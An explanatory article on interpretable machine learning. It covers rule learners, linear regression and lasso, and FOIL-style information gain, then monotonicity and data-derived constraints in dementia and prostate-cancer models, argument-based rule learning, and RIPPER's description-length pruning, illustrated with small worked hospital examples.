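# Comprehensible rule learning and linear regression: making learned models easier for experts to read and check

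## What does it mean for an expert to be able to read a learned model?

A learning algorithm takes records of past cases and produces a model, a procedure that predicts the outcome of a new case. Some models hold so many numbers that nobody can trace how they reach a prediction. Rule learners, linear regressions and simple text classifiers produce something that a doctor or a loan officer can read: a handful of if-then statements, a weighted sum, or two lists of words. Research on comprehensible learning looks for ways to build models that experts can understand and check, and are willing to use. A readable form does not guarantee that experts will be willing to use a model. In *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*, which describes a project that began in 1998, Pazzani reported that experts were often reluctant to trust accurate learned models because the models did not use the tests and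 abstractions the experts relied on.

### One data set and three models

Suppose a hospital wants to use the records of six earlier patients to predict which patients will stay longer than a week. The numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand.

| Patient | Age | Admissions in the past year | Lives alone | Words in the admission note | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | no | ankle, sprain, walking | 2 |
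| B | 50 | 1 | yes | chest, pain, settled | 4 |
| C | 60 | 0 | yes | wrist, fracture, walking | 4 |
| D | 70 | 2 | no | breathless, frail, swelling | 8 |
| E | 80 | 0 | no | chest, pain, walking | 4 |
| F | 90 | 1 | yes | fall, confused, frail | 10 |

A rule learner could produce this model from the table:

1. If the patient had no admissions in the past year, predict a short stay.
2. If the patient is older than 65, predict a long stay.
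3. Otherwise, predict a short stay.

Each condition, such as "older than 65", is a test. A rule joins one or more tests with "and" and attaches a predicted class, in this case a short or a long stay. The three lines form a decision list. The hospital tries the rules from the top and uses the first one that matches, and the last line is a default for patients who match no earlier rule. The list predicts the correct class for all six patients.

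The order of the rules matters because the second one holds only for patients whom the first doesn't match. Read alone, the second rule is wrong about patient E, who is 80 and went home after four days. A rule set avoids this problem because its rules have no order and each includes all of its own tests, as in "if the patient is older than 65 and had at least one admission, predict a long stay". But two rules in a set can match the same case and disagree. *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, 2012) introduces the field with toy data on 18 people and the cars they drive. One man matches both a rule for sports cars and a rule for small cars, so the model needs a further procedure to choose between them. *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) acknowledges that each format has a drawback for the reader. An ordered rule depends on the rules before it, while an unordered rule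 no longer has a strictly logical reading because the model needs a procedure for settling conflicts.

The same model can also be written in different forms. Kliegr (2017) presents one five-rule model, which predicts whether the weather allows a game, as a list of rules, as a decision tree (a branching series of tests with a class at the end of each branch) and as a table. All three make the same predictions.

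Linear regression gives a different kind of model. It predicts the number of days as a weighted sum:

days = −3 + 0.1 × age + 2 × admissions + 1 × lives alone

Here "lives alone" is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights are the model's coefficients, and a reader can interpret each one separately. For example, if age and living arrangements stay the same, one more admission in the past year goes with two more days in hospital. For patient D the equation gives −3 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 8 days, which is correct. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. For these patients the squared errors add up to 4, since the equation is exact for C and D and one day out for each of the others. If the hospital only wants to know whether a stay will be long, it can compare the prediction with seven days, and the equation then also classifies all six patients correctly.

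A text classifier assigns a document to a class based on its words. One simple form, the prototype classifier, gives each class a list of terms and picks the class whose list shares the most terms with the document. For the admission notes, the lists might be "breathless, confused, frail" for long stays and "settled, sprain, walking" for short ones. A new note with the words "breathless", "settled" and "walking" is then classified as a short stay, because it shares two terms with the short-stay list and one with the long-stay list. Other text classifiers give every word a weight and add up the weights, so they are linear models with one variable per word. Readable reasons are useful in a text classifier because a person can respond to them. Pazzani describes a text-filtering program that gives its reasons for a classification, lets the user reject a reason, and revises its profile of the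 user accordingly.

### Error on new cases

The algorithm built all three models from the same six patients, who make up the training data. All three classify those patients correctly, but this is weak evidence that any of them will work on a seventh. The important measure is predictive error, the error on data that the algorithm did not use to fit the model. If the hospital has plenty of records, it can set some aside as a test set. Otherwise, it can use cross-validation, which involves dividing the data into parts, fitting the model to all but one, and measuring the error on the part left out. The hospital repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the errors.

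With six patients, each part can be a single patient. The regression equation that best fits patients B to F predicts a stay of −1.3 days for patient A, who stayed two days. When each patient is left out in turn, the average error is about two days, compared with two thirds of a day on the training data. The gap comes from overfitting, because an equation with four adjustable numbers can fit chance details in six records as easily as any real pattern. Rule learners also overfit. Fürnkranz points out that if the records contain errors, a learner that has to classify every training example correctly will build rules to explain the errors as well.

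### A price on complexity

Many methods for building readable models minimise some version of a single quantity:

error + λ × complexity

The error is measured on the training data. Complexity may be the number of rules, tests or variables, and λ (lambda) sets how much extra error we accept to reduce complexity by one unit. If we measure the complexity of the hospital's equation by its number of variables, the total with all three is 4 + 3λ. If the hospital drops "lives alone" and fits the equation again, the squared error rises to about 5.5 and the total becomes 5.5 + 2λ. The shorter equation therefore has the lower total when λ exceeds about 1.5.

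The lasso is the case in which the model is a linear regression and complexity is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients:

sum of squared errors + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ|)

The lasso penalty usually excludes the constant term. It shrinks the other coefficients and sets some of them to exactly zero. A penalty on squared coefficients almost vanishes near zero, so it tends to leave many small coefficients in the equation. The lasso penalty grows at the same rate λ however small the coefficient is, so a variable that reduces the error at a lower rate stays out of the model. The resulting model is sparse, meaning that few variables have non-zero coefficients. The size of the penalty also depends on the units. In the hospital's equation, age has a coefficient of 1 if measured in decades and 0.1 if measured in years, so the penalty on age would be ten times larger with decades, even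 though the predictions are the same. Analysts therefore usually put the variables on a common scale before they fit a lasso.

The complexity term can reduce overfitting and make a model easier to read, but the best λ for one purpose may not be the best for the other. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, note that preferring simple models has worked well against overfitting, which is why most rule learners have a strong preference for them. However, Kliegr cites a 1999 analysis by Pedro Domingos showing that the simpler of two models with the same training error is not necessarily more accurate on new cases. An analyst who sets λ by cross-validation gets the value that predicts best, but the model may still have forty variables. Someone who needs a model that fits on a card will have to choose a larger λ and accept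 any loss of accuracy. This choice assumes that smaller models are easier to understand, but experiments with readers have produced conflicting results.

### Four things a reader may want

"Readable" can mean several things, and a model can be readable in one sense but not another. The most modest sense is that an expert can follow a single prediction. For patient F this takes a few seconds. She had an admission in the past year, so the first rule does not apply, and she is older than 65, so the second does. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that a whole rule set describes the model, while the one rule that matches a case explains that case. An expert could follow every prediction of a list with five hundred rules and still have no idea how it treats patients in general.

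A reader who understands the whole model should be able to say what it will predict for a new patient. Comprehensibility is how well a given reader can understand the model, follow it and predict what it will do. Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more comprehensible than another if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. This definition does not depend on whether the user believes the model.

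An expert can understand a model without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model which states that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but which nobody would believe. They use "justifiability" to mean agreement with what the user already knows, and consider one model more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that this knowledge imposes. If the hospital's equation had a coefficient of −2 for earlier admissions, a doctor could work out the sum just as easily but would probably reject the equation. Credibility affects acceptance but is different from it. Acceptance is a reader's stated willingness to use a model, which researchers usually record as a rating. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be about the same as today's is clear and agrees with experience, but a user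 may still find it unsatisfying as an explanation.

Finally, a reader may want to find out where the model is wrong. Putting numbers into the hospital's equation reveals a mistake: it predicts that a 20-year-old with no earlier admissions who lives with others will stay for minus one day. The youngest patient in the data was 40, and the equation extends the line to younger ages. All three coefficients have the sign that a doctor would expect, so a reader who checks only whether the equation looks sensible will miss the mistake. Kliegr describes a common use of learned rules in which an expert goes through a list and removes those that look spurious. This can lead to the opposite error, because the expert judges by existing knowledge and may remove surprising rules that are true along with those that are false.

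### How comprehensibility became a goal

The goal of making learned models readable is about as old as the field. Ryszard Michalski set out a comprehensibility postulate in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983). According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, it holds that the descriptions a learning program generates should resemble the way people represent knowledge, and Michalski considered this "crucial". They add that later researchers rarely did more with the postulate than equate comprehensibility with simplicity.

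In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues summarise in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires the system to teach its hypothesis to a human, who then performs better than a human who has studied only the training data. A rule that people can read easily but learn nothing from would fail this last criterion. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to test a system against it before their own. In their experiment, participants could not learn a concept about relations between things from examples, but applied it correctly once they had the definition that a learning program had produced.

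Clark and Niblett designed their CN2 algorithm to produce accurate rules quickly and to keep them as short as possible "for the sake of comprehensibility". They tested it on three medical diagnosis tasks. They recognised that short rules usually have to misclassify some of the training data, and that choosing how much to misclassify means trading accuracy against simplicity. The λ in the penalised objective sets the same trade-off numerically. For much of the following period, researchers focused mostly on accuracy. Muggleton and colleagues suggest this was because accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility had no comparable measure.

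### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

Another way to give an expert something to read is to train an opaque model and then add an explanation. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) uses the usual terms, calling this post-hoc interpretability and calling interpretability that comes from a model's design intrinsic. The paper counts rules and linear models as intrinsically interpretable only if they are small enough. A model can still be opaque when every part of it is open to inspection, as a regression with three thousand coefficients would be to a doctor.

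*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes Trepan, an early post-hoc method. Trepan feeds cases to a trained neural network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that approximates them. Other methods, such as LIME, fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one prediction and don't explain the network as a whole.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this approach is wrong in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, and that developers should build models that are interpretable in the first place. If an extracted tree agrees with its network on 95 cases in 100, then in the other five the expert is inspecting reasoning that did not produce the decision. Running both models on a case shows whether they disagree, but when they do, the tree cannot explain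 the network's decision. The hospital could avoid this problem by using the tree instead of the network. This can be worth doing, because Craven found that where neural networks predicted better than decision trees learned directly from the data, the trees that Trepan extracted from the networks also predicted better and were about as complex. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much accuracy a readable model loses in a particular domain, and Rudin's advice is easiest to follow where it loses little or none.

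## Why do learned rules contain tests that experts reject, and how can they be kept out?

A hospital that learns rules directly from its records doesn't have to ask whether an explanation matches the model, because the rules are the model. Its doctors may still refuse to use them. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, ran into this problem when they tried to learn rules for recognising the early signs of dementia. Their records came from a registry of Alzheimer's disease and held each patient's answers to two short questionnaires on memory and orientation, along with age, sex and years of education. In ordinary practice a doctor adds up the errors and compares the total with a threshold. In earlier work on the same problem, the group had found that learned rules, decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks all predicted better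 than the threshold, and that none of them was much better than the others. Rules therefore seemed the obvious choice, since a doctor could follow them. One list, learned from 300 patients, read as follows:

1. If the patient has more than five years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, predict normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than two repetitions to recite an address correctly and is older than 86, predict normal.
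3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than nine years of education and made fewer than two mistakes when recalling the address later, predict normal.
4. Otherwise, predict impaired.

The list is short and anyone can apply it, but the first rule treats not knowing the date as a sign of being normal. A 70-year-old with eight years of education who answers every question correctly matches none of the first three rules, so the list classifies this person as impaired. If the same person forgets the date and the name of the street, the first rule matches and the list predicts normal. The second rule similarly treats great age and slow learning of the address as signs of health. In total, four of the seven tests in the list treat something that suggests impairment as a sign of health.

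### How a rule learner chooses its tests

FOCL, the program that learned this list, extends an earlier rule learner called FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990. FOIL learns rules for one class at a time. The examples of that class are the positives and all the other examples are the negatives. The program starts with a rule that has no tests, and so matches everything, and works as follows:

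1. Score every test that could be added to the rule, and add the one with the highest score.
2. Keep only the examples that still match, and choose the next test from these in the same way.
3. Stop adding tests when the rule matches no negatives, or very few.
4. Remove the positives that the finished rule covers, and start a new rule for the rest.
5. Stop when the rules cover all or nearly all of the positives.

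The score is called information gain. Suppose the rule matches p0 positives and n0 negatives before the program adds a test, and p1 positives and n1 negatives afterwards. Then

gain = p1 × [log₂(p1/(p1+n1)) − log₂(p0/(p0+n0))]

The expression in brackets measures how far the test raises the share of positives among the matching examples. It equals 1 if the share doubles. Multiplying by p1 favours tests that keep many positives, so a test that keeps one positive and no negatives can score lower than one that keeps fifty positives and some negatives.

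We can trace the procedure with the six hospital patients from the earlier example. The positive class is a long stay, meaning more than a week, and only D and F had one. The program can use only age, admissions and living arrangements. The test "older than 65" matches D, F and E, so its gain is 2 × [log₂(2/3) − log₂(2/6)] = 2. The test "at least one admission" matches D, F and B, so its gain is also 2. "Lives alone" matches F, B and C. One third of them had a long stay, the same share as among all six patients, so the gain is 0. The program has to break the tie between the first two tests. If it takes the age test, it can then add the admissions test, which removes E for a further gain of 1.17. The finished rule predicts a long stay for patients who are older than 65 and had at least one admission. It covers both D and F, so no positives are left and the program stops.

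FOCL runs this procedure once for each class, which produces rules for normal patients and rules for impaired ones, and then combines them into one decision list. To avoid judging rules by the data they came from, Pazzani and colleagues learned the rules from two thirds of the training patients and used the other third to arrange them. The simpler method sorts the rules by estimated accuracy. The other method starts with a list that contains only the default and repeatedly adds the rule, or the first part of a rule, that improves accuracy most, until no addition helps. Over 50 random divisions into 210 training patients and 105 test patients, lists built by the second method classified 90.6% of the test patients correctly, compared with 86.0% for sorted lists and 86.7% for decision trees from C4.5, a standard program of the time.

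### Near-ties and small samples

The gain formula counts examples and takes no account of what a test means. Suppose that 100 normal and 100 impaired patients match an unfinished rule for the normal class. One available test, which a neurologist would find perverse, matches 60 of the normal patients and 20 of the impaired ones:

60 × [log₂(60/80) − log₂(100/200)] = 35.1

Another test, which the neurologist would expect to see, matches 55 and 16:

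55 × [log₂(55/71) − log₂(100/200)] = 34.7

FOIL adds the perverse test. If that test had matched one more impaired patient, its gain would have been 34.0 and FOIL would have chosen the expected test. The expected test also matches a higher share of normal patients, 77% compared with 75%. A difference in gain this small is no reason to prefer the test that the neurologist will reject, but a program that always takes the highest score cannot treat the two as equal.

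Chance can also produce a perverse test when few examples are left. Each test added to a rule leaves fewer patients for choosing the next test. Suppose six normal and six impaired patients still match, and consider a test that has nothing to do with dementia and matches each patient with a probability of one half. The probability that it matches at least five of the normal patients and at most one of the impaired is about 1.2%. But the program tries every variable at every threshold, and if a hundred of these tests are useless and independent, the probability that at least one looks this good is about 70%. With a hundred patients in each class, an equally lopsided result would practically never happen by chance.

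Pazzani and colleagues give both explanations, and add that errors in the records make the second problem worse. A doctor may have misdiagnosed a patient, someone may have scored an answer wrongly, or a patient may have guessed the day of the week correctly. Pruning, which removes tests or rules that contribute little, helps because the last tests in a rule rest on the fewest patients, but it didn't solve the problem here. The lists sorted by accuracy contained 18.63 tests on average, of which 12.13 pointed the wrong way, while the shorter lists from the second method contained 4.65, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong way. Most of the bad tests were gone, but so were most of the good ones, and nearly half of those left were still objectionable.

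If a test is meaningless, we would expect it to point the wrong way about half the time, but in the longer lists about two thirds did. The order of learning may be part of the reason. Once the program has covered and removed the typical normal patients, the normal patients that remain are those who did badly on something, and a rule that describes them will tend to include what they did badly on. This is only a guess, but the rule about very old patients who needed several repetitions seems to describe such a group.

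### Removing tests that point the wrong way

To keep these tests out, Pazzani and colleagues tried a small change to step 1. Before learning starts, an expert supplies monotonicity constraints by specifying whether a higher value of a variable can only raise, or can only lower, the likelihood of a class. When FOCL builds a rule, it discards every test that contradicts a constraint and scores the rest as before. In a rule for normal patients, for example, it may consider whether the number of mistakes in recalling the address is below a threshold, but never whether the number is above a threshold. For a yes-or-no variable, the expert specifies which value may count as a sign of which class. If the expert leaves a variable unconstrained, FOCL considers tests in both directions.

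This took little work for the dementia data. The questionnaires record errors, so a higher value nearly always means a worse answer, and that one principle covers most of the variables. The researchers also specified that the likelihood of impairment rises with age and falls with education. In the near-tie above, the constraint would remove the first test and FOCL would choose the second, losing 0.4 from a score of 35.

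A few years before the dementia study, in 1993, Peter Clark and Stan Matwin had restricted the CN2 rule learner in this way, using qualitative knowledge about a physical system. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, later applied monotonicity to models that estimate probabilities. Their reason was statistical, since knowing the direction of an effect leaves fewer models to choose between when there are few examples. The dementia study put more emphasis on whether a doctor would accept the result.

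One of the lists that FOCL learned under the constraints was this:

1. If the patient has more than five years of education and made fewer than two mistakes in recalling the address, predict normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has more than eleven years of education and made fewer than two errors in saying the months backwards, predict normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than seventeen years of education, predict normal.
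4. Otherwise, predict impaired.

The filter also guarantees that if the list as a whole classifies a patient as impaired, a worse value on any constrained variable can't change the prediction to normal. The worse value can't make a rule for normal patients start matching, and if a rule for impaired patients made the prediction, that rule still matches. So the list can't reclassify the 70-year-old as normal for forgetting the date.

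The monotonicity constraint guarantees only the direction of each test. The third rule of the new list classifies a retired professor with eighteen years of education as normal even after getting every question wrong. This rule uses education in the direction the constraint requires, but it uses education alone, and a monotonicity constraint can't require a screening rule to use the screening questions.

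The constraints had almost no effect on accuracy. Over 50 trials, FOCL classified about 90.7% of the test patients correctly with them and 90.6% without them. The constrained lists were slightly shorter, with 4.30 tests on average. The researchers also inverted all the constraints, so that greater age, for example, could only count as a sign of health. Accuracy fell significantly, to 88.1%, which suggests that the original constraints were broadly correct. But the drop was small given that every constraint was reversed, and the resulting lists were still more accurate than the trees from C4.5. Many different models fit data like these about equally well, so good accuracy is weak evidence that a list's tests make sense. An analyst who gave the program one mistaken constraint among twenty would probably not notice it in the test results.

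### What the experts said

To test whether the change affected acceptance, Pazzani and colleagues drew 16 random samples of 200 patients and learned two lists from each, one with the constraints and one without. They printed the 32 lists on separate sheets, shuffled them, and asked two neurologists to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
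|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of rating with number of violations | .433 | .623 |
| Correlation of rating with number of tests | .208 | .020 |
| Correlation of rating with number of rules | .278 | .011 |

Both neurologists rated the constrained lists a little over two points higher, and the difference was statistically significant for each. Their ratings were more closely related to the number of violations than to the length of the list. Pazzani and colleagues give the sizes of these correlations without signs, but it is clear from their discussion that more violations went with lower ratings. The stronger link to violations was the more novel result, because most work at the time equated understandable rules with short ones.

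The correlations are limited evidence about the effect of length because nearly all the lists in the study were short. A typical list had four or five tests, and the average numbers of tests and rules differed by less than 10% between the two conditions. When length hardly varies, it can't account for much of the variation in ratings. The correlations show that the direction of the tests matters more than one test more or less among very short lists, but we can't infer from them how a neurologist would compare a list of five tests with two violations to a list of forty tests with none.

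The bigger weakness is that there were only two raters. The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its aim was to make rules comprehensible, so he or she could probably guess which lists the researchers hoped would do well. The second neurologist's ratings are more valuable because he or she had no connection with the project and didn't know its purpose. The significance tests concern the 16 pairs of lists, so they support the claim that these two people would prefer other constrained lists from the same data, but they don't show whether other neurologists would agree. The independent neurologist would almost never have followed the rules with perverse tests, and was still mostly unwilling to follow the constrained lists, which he or she rated 2.38 out of 10 on average.

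The study measured acceptance, although it describes its subject as comprehensibility. The neurologists did not have to apply the lists or predict their outputs, and the list with the date rule is about as easy to apply as the list that replaced it. A fairer reading is that violations make experts unwilling to use a model they understand.

*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001) extended this work to a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability in children. The researchers again learned rules with and without constraints and asked experts how willing they would be to use them. The constrained rules were at least as accurate on both data sets, and on average the experts were more willing to use them. The second problem makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to dementia questionnaires, in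 which the right direction for nearly every variable is obvious in advance. However, both studies come from the same group, and both asked experts for their opinions of written rules rather than following doctors who used the rules on patients.

### Taking the direction from the data

An expert may not be available, or may not know whether a variable should count for or against a prediction. Pazzani (1998), in *Learning with Globally Predictive Tests*, proposed a restriction that needs no expert. A rule may contain a test only if that test, applied alone to all the data, also favours the class that the rule predicts. In the hospital example, one of the three patients who live alone had a long stay, the same proportion as among all patients (two of six). Because living alone does not make a long stay more likely in these data, the restriction would keep "lives alone" out of every rule for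 long stays, even if it seemed useful after two or three other tests.

The restriction addresses the problem of shrinking samples. A test added late may look good by accident among the last twelve patients, but it must now also indicate the same class across all patients. Suppose the perverse test in the near-tie example matched 60 normal and 20 impaired patients among the 200 who satisfied the earlier tests, and 10 normal and 80 impaired among another 200 who did not. Over all 400 patients, it matches 70 normal and 100 impaired, so it is a sign of impairment and the program may not use it in a rule for normal patients.

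But if the first 200 patients were the whole data set, the same test would pass, because it does favour the normal class in those data. The restriction requires each test to agree with the overall pattern in the records, whereas an expert judges by what he or she knows about the world. The two will usually agree, but a doctor may object to a globally predictive test when the records are misleading, for instance because a clinic sees only those old people who are fit enough to travel.

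The restriction also has a drawback, because some variables are informative only in combination. For example, a study of two drugs might have four equal groups of patients, who take neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both. If only the patients who take exactly one drug recover, then half of the patients on each drug recover, and so do half of those not on it. No single test favours either class, so the restriction forbids all of them, although two tests together predict every outcome correctly. Exact cancellation like this must be rare in real records. Weaker forms, in which a variable reverses its meaning for one subgroup, are more plausible and are sometimes the most interesting thing in the data.

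Pazzani reported that the restriction, which was mainly meant to make rules easier to understand, also improved accuracy on a number of problems. In the dementia study, accuracy stayed the same. An improvement makes sense if many of the forbidden tests arose by chance in small samples.

Both filters are absolute, so they reject a violating test however strong the evidence for it. Yet according to the dementia study, unexpected tests could be tolerated if accuracy required them, and might even lead to new insights. The researchers planned a softer version. Pazzani (2000), in a journal paper also called *Learning with globally predictive tests*, described one for the data-based restriction: the program prefers rules without violations, but allows a rule with a violation if it is statistically significantly better than the alternatives. In the near-tie, the difference between 60 and 20 and 55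 and 16 is far from significant, so the program chooses the expected test. If the perverse test matched 90 normal patients and only 5 impaired ones, its gain would be 83 against 34.7, and the program would accept it. An expert who then sees a strange test in a rule at least knows that there was strong evidence for it in the data. This seems to be the better design for anyone who hopes to learn something from the rules, although a program that tries thousands of tests will also find a few that pass a significance test by chance.

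*ESC-Rules* (Glauer, West and colleagues, 2022) made the trade-off part of training. Its system learns weighted rules that predict a number, minimising the error together with a penalty for rules that conflict with a formal description of the field, including constraints that the user specifies. This penalty has the same form as the complexity penalty but measures disagreement instead of size.

### Asking about one case at a time

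Monotonicity constraints suit questionnaires in which every wrong answer is a bad sign, but much expert knowledge does not have this form. A doctor may be unable to say how living alone affects length of stay in general, but still easily explain why one particular patient stayed for ten days. The method in *Argument based machine learning* (Možina, Žabkar and Bratko, 2007) uses such explanations. The expert gives reasons for the class of some individual examples, and the learner must find rules that explain those examples in terms of the expert's reasons.

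The program ABCN2 extends the rule learner CN2. When an expert gives an argument for an example, at least one learned rule that covers the example must include the expert's reasons among its tests. If a doctor says that patient F stayed for ten days because she was confused after a fall, some rule that covers F must test for confusion. ABCN2 can add other tests and chooses any thresholds itself. The argument only has to hold for F, so the doctor isn't claiming that every confused patient stays long.

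Explaining every example would take too much of an expert's time. *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, Guid and colleagues, 2008) describes a procedure in which the expert explains only the difficult ones. The program learns a set of rules and uses repeated cross-validation to find the example that the rules predict worst. The expert explains why this example belongs to its class. The program learns again with this argument and searches for a counterexample, which is a case of the opposite class that the rules now predict worse because of the argument. The expert then adds to the argument what distinguishes the two cases.

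The researchers tried this on the chess concept of a bad bishop, one that its own side's pawns hem in. Strong players agree fairly well on which bishops are bad but find the concept hard to define. Two expert players judged 200 positions, 100 for learning and 100 for testing, and a chess program supplied about a hundred numerical features of each position. Using only these features, ABCN2 learned four rules that classified about 72% of the test positions correctly. The first difficult case was a good bishop that the rules did not classify as good. The experts explained that the pawns did not seriously restrict its movement, which none of the existing features measured, so the researchers added a feature for it. The next counterexample was a bad bishop that scored well on the new feature. The experts pointed out that this one had more pawns on squares of its own colour, some of them in the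 centre, and the researchers added a feature for that too. The resulting rule, that a bishop is not bad if it has at least four squares available and the score for obstructive pawns is at most 32, covered 39 of the 100 learning positions without an error. After eight rounds, accuracy on the test positions was 95%.

The arguments account for only part of the rise from 72% to 95%, because five new features were also added to the data during the process, and any rule learner could have used them. The two experts who supplied the explanations had also judged the bishops and were among the paper's authors, so the rules were trained to match the opinions of people who were helping to write them. Still, the questions led to features that nobody had thought to include at the start. *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, a later position paper, treats this as normal, since experts cannot provide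 all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some results first. Even then, the experts could not always put their knowledge into usable form. One bishop was good because together with the queen it threatened the opposing king, and the researchers found no practical way to turn that into a feature.

Možina's dissertation, *Argumentirano strojno učenje* (2009), compared ABCN2 with plain CN2 on several problems, including welfare claims, credit decisions and infections in elderly patients. ABCN2 did better in every experiment, but each one needed an expert's time, and there were too few for a valid statistical test. Možina therefore tested whether worthless arguments do harm, and found that random ones did not make the learned models less accurate. In the dementia study, by contrast, inverted constraints lowered accuracy by two and a half percentage points. The results probably differ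 because a monotonicity constraint restricts the learner more. It applies to every test in every rule, while an argument affects only the rules for one example, and the learner can add useful tests to a useless reason.

That freedom also makes arguments a less reliable way to keep bad tests out. They ensure that expected reasons appear in some of the rules, but the program can still put a perverse test next to them, or in a rule for examples that nobody explained. An expert who wants no rule ever to count forgetfulness as a sign of health needs the filter. Možina also added a correction that addresses one cause of perverse tests without an expert's help. It lowers a rule's estimated quality according to how many candidate rules the program tried before finding it, because the best of a thousand candidates looks better than it is. With this correction, even CN2 without arguments produced significantly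 more accurate models.

### Constraints from a survey of clinicians

The dementia studies used a few hundred patients, and one might expect the problem to disappear with enough data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tested monotonicity constraints on 85,432 patients with prostate cancer. Its models used 23 variables to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. They were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of a hundred or more decision trees. Unlike a rule list, such a model is too large for anyone to read as a whole, so the researchers plotted how the average prediction changes when one variable changes while the others stay fixed.

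Even a model trained on 68,345 patients produced plots that a clinician would reject. As the stage of the tumour advanced, predicted survival fell, rose and fell again. Similar reversals appeared for the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood and for one of the grades that pathologists give to the cancer cells. Small samples could explain the reversals that occurred where the data were thin, but others occurred where there were plenty of patients. Vallon and colleagues think that part of the explanation is that the data do not determine a single best model. Near-ties also occur between whole models, so many models predict equally well but behave differently, and training does not favour those that a doctor would find sensible.

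To choose the constraints, the researchers asked five clinicians in a survey how an increase in each variable would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. Where a majority agreed that the effect always went one way, the researchers discussed the variable with their main clinical collaborator. They ended up with nine constraints, each specifying that survival falls as one variable rises. These variables were age, other illnesses, antigen level, and six measures of how advanced or aggressive the cancer is. The researchers left the other variables unconstrained. This procedure is better than relying on one expert because it reveals disagreements before a constraint is set. It also yields constraints mainly where the answer is uncontroversial.

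The constraints removed the reversals without reducing accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a patient who survived above one who did not, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It was 0.77 for both models with the full training data. The researchers then trained pairs of models on random samples of between 100 and 8,000 patients, 300 times for each size. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients, as Altendorf and colleagues would have predicted, and the two did equally well with larger samples. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge made the predictions worse, as they had in the dementia study.

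Six clinicians then compared the two kinds of model. Each saw 36 patients, with two bar charts per patient, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model. Each chart showed the five variables that had influenced the prediction most and the direction of their influence. The clinicians had to choose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. They were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two explanations differed more, with each additional unit on the researchers' measure of difference raising the odds by about a third. This doesn't establish that the clinicians preferred constrained models overall, and it is not strong evidence, since the p-value was 0.031 and only one clinician judged each patient. The task was also harder than the one the neurologists had in 1997. A neurologist could object immediately on reading that not knowing the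 date is a sign of being normal, whereas a clinician could see only how the model treated one patient at a time and might never come across a case in which it went wrong.

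## How can a rule learner be held to a few short rules?

A monotonicity constraint controls the direction of each test but does not limit the number of tests in a model. Model length depends heavily on the learning procedure, as the two ways of arranging rules in the dementia study showed. Greedy learners build rules one test at a time and remove whatever contributes little. Other learners include the number of rules or tests in the quantity they minimise and search for the best model as a whole.

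### Growing rules and cutting them back

Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, introduced RIPPER, a greedy learner that researchers still use as a baseline. It starts with the rarest class and works as follows:

1. Grow: Set aside a third of the data. On the other two thirds, add tests by information gain until the rule matches no negatives.
2. Prune: Try deleting the last test, the last two tests, and so on. Keep the version that does best on the third that was set aside.
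3. Repeat: Remove the examples that the rule covers and grow another. Stop when a new rule is wrong at least half the time, or when the whole set of rules has become too long for what it explains.
4. Optimise: Return to each rule in turn and build two alternatives, one from scratch and one by adding tests to the existing rule. Keep the best of the three versions, then grow new rules for any positives left uncovered.

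The version of RIPPER in Weka, a widely used collection of learning programs, runs the optimisation step twice by default. It also deletes any rule that makes the whole set worse.

RIPPER uses the minimum description length principle to decide what is "too long" and "worse". If we wanted to send the class of every patient to someone who already had all the other data, we could send the rules, followed by a list of the patients the rules misclassify. The best set of rules is the one that makes this whole message shortest, in bits.

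For example, suppose there are 200 patients and 64 possible tests, so that naming a test takes 6 bits. The current rules make 20 errors. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 patients from 200, so it takes about 90 bits to specify which ones are wrong. A new rule with two tests costs 12 bits. If it corrects three errors, the list of exceptions shrinks by 9.8 bits and the rule isn't worth sending. If it corrects four, the saving is 13.2 bits and the rule stays. (RIPPER's actual code for rules is a little more complicated.)

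This is another case of error + λ × complexity, but the coding scheme sets λ instead of the analyst. As a result, the rules get longer as the data grow. With 20,000 patients and the same error rates, a rule that corrects the same share of cases as the rejected one would save nearly 1,000 bits and still take only 12 to encode. Description length shows how many rules the data can support, which may be far more than a doctor wants to read.

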